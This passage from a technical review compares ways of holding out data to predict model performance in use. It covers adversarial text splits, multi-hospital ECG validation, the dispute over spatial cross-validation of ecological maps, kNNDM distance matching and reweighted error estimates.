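Even these shares do not show that reward models transfer better than agents. Clymer and colleagues selected shifts on which fine-tuning did badly. Mittal and colleagues trained on three environments whose tasks all reward the same skill, while Liu and colleagues trained on one environment at a time and chose environments that require different skills. The models may also have been familiar with some of the held-out subsets from pretraining.

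Both detector studies use AUC and hold out whole datasets, but their results can't be ranked against each other. Fomin pools the scores from all held-out datasets into one AUC, while Sadhu and colleagues compute an AUC for each dataset and average them. Fomin's probes also train on tens of thousands of prompts, whereas Sadhu and colleagues' compliance probe trains on at most about 160 pairs of texts.

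## Whether held-out subsets predict performance in use

Developers usually want to know how well a model will perform on later data. The score on a held-out subset predicts this well only if the later data differ from the training data about as much as that subset does. Researchers can check this by collecting new data and comparing the model's score on them with its scores on different splits.

### Seven language tasks and new text

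Søgaard and colleagues made this comparison in 2020 for seven language tasks. They used each dataset's standard split if it had one, random splits, a split that tests on the longest texts, and their adversarial splits. They then tested on new samples of text that users would expect a model to handle, such as articles from another news agency or tweets from the following day.

The new text was not very different from the old. In the part-of-speech tagging task, a simple classifier could tell the development data from the standard test data 64% of the time, and from the new sample 69%.

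The table shows the percentage of a simple baseline's errors that each model removed. The last row instead gives the size of the error, so lower is better there.

| Task | Standard | Random | Longest texts | Adversarial | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.1 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 92.7 |
| Word classification | 52.0 | 52.7 | 23.2 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Detecting two swapped words | 80.0 | 80.8 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 45.0 |
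| Writing headlines | 7.3 | 9.5 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Predicting emojis | – | 12.5 | 19.6 | −4.0 | 9.1 |
| Sorting news by topic | – | 68.1 | 72.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Effort needed to correct a translation (error) | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks, the length-based split on five and the adversarial splits on four. Søgaard and colleagues report a mean squared error against the new samples of 0.179 for standard splits, 0.030 for random ones, 0.015 for the length-based split and 0.011 for adversarial ones.

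The first figure covers only the five tasks with a standard split, and it does not match the published scores, which give about 0.050. Random splits have an error of about 0.042 on the same five tasks, so standard splits were only slightly worse. The other three figures cover all seven tasks, but one task, detecting swapped words, accounts for more than half of each. Without it, they fall to about 0.015, 0.008 and 0.004, in the same order.

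Adversarial splits therefore gave the best forecast on average, but they overestimated performance by 26 points for swapped words and underestimated it by 13 points for emojis. A developer with a single task would not know whether to expect an overestimate or an underestimate.

A random split can also lead to the wrong choice of model. The last layer of the part-of-speech model labels all the words of a sentence jointly. Removing this layer lowered the model's score on random splits from 96.2% to 95.2%, but significantly improved its score on the new text, from 92.7% to 93.0%.

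Søgaard and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several independent test sets, which also let researchers test whether a difference between models holds across datasets. When this is not feasible, they recommend several biased splits rather than several random ones.

Independent test sets also go out of date. In the headline task, a model trained on news from 1999 to 2003 beat the baseline on 2004 headlines by about twice as much as a model trained on a similar amount of news from 1994 to 1998. One small reason was that newspapers were increasingly writing "US" instead of "U.S."

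### Forecasting performance at a new hospital

In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) tested how well leave-one-subset-out predicts performance on a new source. They used 103,438 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources, each made up of one or more hospitals. The models had to recognise up to 17 heart rhythms and conditions.

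1. Set one source aside to play the part of a new hospital.
2. Using only the other four, estimate the model's AUC twice, once with four random folds and once by leaving out one source at a time.
3. Train a model on all four sources and measure its AUC on the source set aside.
4. Subtract this AUC from each estimate, and repeat until every source has been the new hospital.

A positive average in the table means that the estimates were too optimistic. The standard deviation across the five sources is in brackets.

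| Model | Random folds | Leave-one-subset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 (0.113) | −0.006 (0.137) |
| Transformer | +0.040 (0.026) | −0.030 (0.034) |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 (0.041) | +0.001 (0.045) |
| Boosted trees | +0.068 (0.033) | +0.004 (0.026) |

Leave-one-subset-out was nearly right on average for three of the four models. It slightly underestimated the transformer's performance, perhaps because the models used for the estimate trained on three sources and the final model on four. But its errors varied more than those of random folds for every model except the boosted trees. A forecast of the residual network's performance at a single hospital could easily be wrong by 0.1. Five sources are too few to measure this variation precisely.

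Testing on held-out groups can underestimate performance in use if the new data differ less from the training data than those groups do. Sheridan (2013) found this for models that predict the activity of chemical compounds. Random splits overestimated how well the models would predict new compounds, and splits that left out whole classes of compound underestimated it. Training on older compounds and testing on newer ones gave the most accurate estimate.

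### The dispute over maps

Environmental scientists have argued about the same problem since at least 2017. They measure something, such as the mass of living trees, at a limited number of places and train a model to predict it everywhere else from climate and satellite data. Nearby places tend to be alike, which scientists call spatial autocorrelation. If the measurements come in clusters, a random split gives almost every test point a close neighbour in the training set, although many places on the map have no training point nearby.

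In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Ploton, Mortier and colleagues showed this with forest surveys of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. Their model had an R² of 0.53 in cross-validation with ten random folds. They then divided the data into 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across, and held out whole clusters. R² fell to 0.14, and the typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. Always predicting the average would have given an error of 82 tonnes per hectare.

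They also tested on one point at a time, removing all training points within a set radius of it. R² was 0.50 without this buffer, about 0.15 with a radius of 50 km and close to zero beyond 100 km. A model given only each place's coordinates did about as well as the one with climate and satellite data. The original model had apparently used those data mainly to identify each place's location, and then predicted a value similar to those nearby.

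Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) reply in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that holding out whole blocks creates a different bias, because it tests the model only on places far from any training point, while a real map also includes places close to one. A block may also contain conditions that occur nowhere else in the data, so the model has to extrapolate more than it would in use.

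They recommend probability sampling instead. Researchers draw new test locations at random from the whole map, giving every location a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the chances are equal, the average squared error on the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average over the map. Test locations close to training points are not a problem, because they make up about the same share of the sample as of the map.

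To compare the methods, Wadoux and colleagues took an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle in the Amazon basin and treated it as the truth, so that they knew the true value everywhere. They drew 500 training locations on a regular grid, at random or in clusters, and trained a model on 28 climate, terrain, soil and satellite variables. They then compared each method's estimate of the model's error with the true error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each layout.

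| Method | Grid or random locations | Clustered locations |
|---|---|---|
| New probability sample of 500 locations | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Random folds | Nearly unbiased | Too optimistic |
| Spatial blocks | Too pessimistic | Too pessimistic |
| One test point with a 350 km buffer | Far too pessimistic | Far too pessimistic |

The experiment supports probability sampling, but it is a harsh test of the buffer method. A circle with a radius of 350 km covers about a quarter of the rectangle, so the method often removed a large part of the training data. Wadoux and colleagues followed the usual advice in choosing this radius, because autocorrelation in the biomass map extended almost that far. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against that advice than against buffers in general.

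Despite the title of the 2021 paper, both sides agree that random folds underestimate error when data are clustered, and Roberts et al. (2017), who recommend blocks, warn that blocks can overestimate it when the model only has to interpolate. But a probability sample requires new measurements at random locations, which can be expensive or impossible in a rainforest.

### Matching the distances

Nearest-neighbour distance matching is a compromise for cases where researchers have only the data they started with. It chooses folds so that test points are about as far from the training data as the places on the map are. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, developed a version for k folds, called kNNDM. It compares two distributions:

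G_map(r) = share of places on the map with a training point within distance r

G_folds(r) = share of held-out points with a training point from another fold within distance r

The statistic W is the area between the two curves:

W = ∫ |G_folds(r) − G_map(r)| dr

W is a Wasserstein distance between two lists of distances, so it has a unit such as kilometres. If W is 0, cross-validation tests the model at exactly the distances that occur on the map.

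The algorithm works as follows:

1. Measure the distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour among the other training points, and from each place on the map to its nearest training point.
2. Test whether the first set of distances is significantly shorter than the second. If not, the training points are not clustered relative to the map, so use random folds and stop.
3. Otherwise, group the training points into q clusters by location. Try up to 100 values of q, from k (the number of folds) to the number of training points.
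4. Where q is larger than k, combine the clusters into k folds, placing neighbouring clusters in different folds where possible.
5. Compute W for each layout and keep the one with the lowest value.

A small q produces large blocks that are far apart. A large q produces small clusters, so most held-out points have a close neighbour in another fold.

### Choosing a layout by W

Suppose a researcher has eight soil samples along a straight road, at kilometres 0, 1, 5, 6, 15, 16, 20 and 21. The model has to predict the soil at kilometres 3, 9, 10, 11, 18, 24, 26 and 27. The distances from these places to the nearest sample, in ascending order, are 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 km.

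The researcher considers three ways of making two folds:

| Layout | Distances for held-out samples (km) | W (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Split each close pair between the folds | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 |
| Keep pairs together, with neighbouring pairs in different folds | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1.1 |
| Put the first four samples in one fold and the last four in the other | 9, 9, 10, 10, 14, 14, 15, 15 | 8.4 |

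Because both lists have eight distances, W is the average difference between the paired distances when each list is in ascending order. For the second layout, the differences are 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1, so W is 9/8, or about 1.1 km. The researcher should choose this layout. The first would probably overestimate performance, and the third would probably underestimate it.

The match is still imperfect, since no held-out sample is tested at 2 or 3 km. The layout with the lowest W is the best of those available but may still not be good, so Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues advise researchers to always look at the two curves as well.

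### How well distance matching works

To test kNNDM, Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues created an artificial map of the Iberian Peninsula from real climate data. They drew 100 training points in each of five patterns, from regular to strongly clustered, and repeated this 100 times. Random folds estimated the prediction error reliably for randomly placed points but not for clustered ones. Spatial blocks usually overestimated the error, and their estimates varied the most. kNNDM was reasonably accurate for all five patterns.

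They also computed the error of the estimate for every layout the algorithm considered, not just the best one. Layouts with a higher W gave worse estimates, and W explained 60% to 73% of the variation in error, depending on the measure of accuracy.

A second simulation, with forest biomass across Europe and 5,000 training points, was less favourable. W explained only 28% of the variation, and kNNDM underestimated the error when points were strongly clustered. Over a whole continent, distance in kilometres is probably a poorer guide to how unfamiliar a place is.

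The number of folds also affects the estimate. For strongly clustered points in the first simulation, two folds gave the lowest W, but the estimate was too pessimistic because each model trained on about half the data. Four or six folds gave better estimates despite a higher W.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the Amazon experiment with two more layouts. One left some areas unsampled, and the other put all the training points outside the region to be mapped. kNNDM gave reliable estimates except in this last layout, where even spatial blocks were too optimistic because no split of the existing data could reproduce conditions missing from it.

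For such cases they recommend using the model only within its "area of applicability", which covers the places whose climate and other predictors differ from the training data no more than those of the held-out points did during cross-validation. The error estimates were closer to the true error inside this area. Random folds give a much smaller area, so their high score applies to less of the map.

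### Reweighting the errors

Even at the right distances, the held-out points may not represent the places where the model will be used. Brenning and Suesse (2026) give the example of air pollution in Germany in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*. Half of the 503 measuring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution varies more and is harder to predict.

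Suppose the average error is 10 units in the cities and 4 elsewhere. An average over the stations would be 7, but the average over the country would be 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 4 = 4.1. Brenning and Suesse therefore give each held-out error a weight:

Estimated error in use = Σ w_i × error_i, where the weights add up to 1

The weights are chosen to give the held-out points the same mix of distances and conditions as the places to be predicted. Single points are held out with buffers of different sizes to cover enough distances.

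In a simulation with known true values, kNNDM removed the bias when points were clustered but not when they came mostly from one end of an environmental gradient. A version of kNNDM that matches distances between features instead of places was biased in both cases. This matters for datasets without locations, such as text, where researchers can match only features. The weighted estimates were nearly unbiased throughout.

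For the German data, weighting lowered the estimated error by about 15% to 35%. This is plausible, but nobody knows the true error. The weighted estimate also depends heavily on a few rural stations and is only about as precise as one from 63 equally weighted stations.

Weighting cannot compensate for conditions that are missing from the data. Søgaard and colleagues doubt that it can work for text at all, because new text was sometimes harder than even their adversarial splits. If new text were only a different mix of the old examples, it could not be harder than the hardest of them. But their splits only approximate the worst case, and the scores are averages over five splits, so the old data may have contained harder examples.

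### Stress tests and estimates

Much of the dispute over maps comes from using one score both as a stress test, to find where a model fails, and as an estimate of how well it will perform in a stated use. The buffer experiment in central Africa is a good stress test because it shows that the model fails about 100 km from the nearest survey. It doesn't give the map's average error, which also depends on how many places are that far from a survey.

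For a stress test, the left-out subset should be unfamiliar in a way researchers can name, such as distance, text length or a reversed shortcut. It can be more extreme than anything expected in use. A graded series of splits is better than one split, and a test-to-test baseline can show whether the task is still possible. Searching for the hardest split is legitimate here, as long as nobody presents the result as typical.

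To estimate performance in use, researchers must describe the intended use before they choose the split. The held-out examples should have the same mix of difficulty and conditions as the data in that use, or at least cover them well enough that weighting can reproduce the mix. A split that is harder than the intended use makes the estimate less accurate. The tested models should also be trained on about as much data as the final model.

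One dataset can support several estimates of performance. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) says that a study with several hospitals may report one score for new patients at the same hospitals and another for patients at a new hospital. It advises against averaging the two because they measure different things. A developer who expects 90% of patients to come from the existing hospitals could still combine the scores with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, since those weights match the expected mix of patients.

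### When the deployment data are unknown

Distance matching and weighting both require knowledge of the data the model will encounter, which a company that releases a model to the public may not have. The company can still report how much the score varies between left-out subsets. Steyerberg's *Validation in prediction research* distinguishes measuring this variation from estimating average performance. If a model's AUC ranges from 0.70 to 0.95 across five hospitals, a sixth hospital should not rely on the average.

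The company can also publish a curve of performance against distance from the training data. Ploton and colleagues used such a curve to assign an expected R² to every place on their map. Users who know their own data can likewise find their expected performance on the curve, provided distance predicts errors well for their task. If the company can list a few likely uses, a separate estimate for each is more useful than a single score for an undefined mixture.

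Once people start using the model, the developer can draw a random sample of real inputs, have people label them and measure the model's accuracy, as Wadoux and colleagues recommend for maps. With 200 independent examples and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. Where errors could be dangerous, people should check the model's answers until this result is available. The developer needs to repeat the measurement from time to time because the inputs may change.
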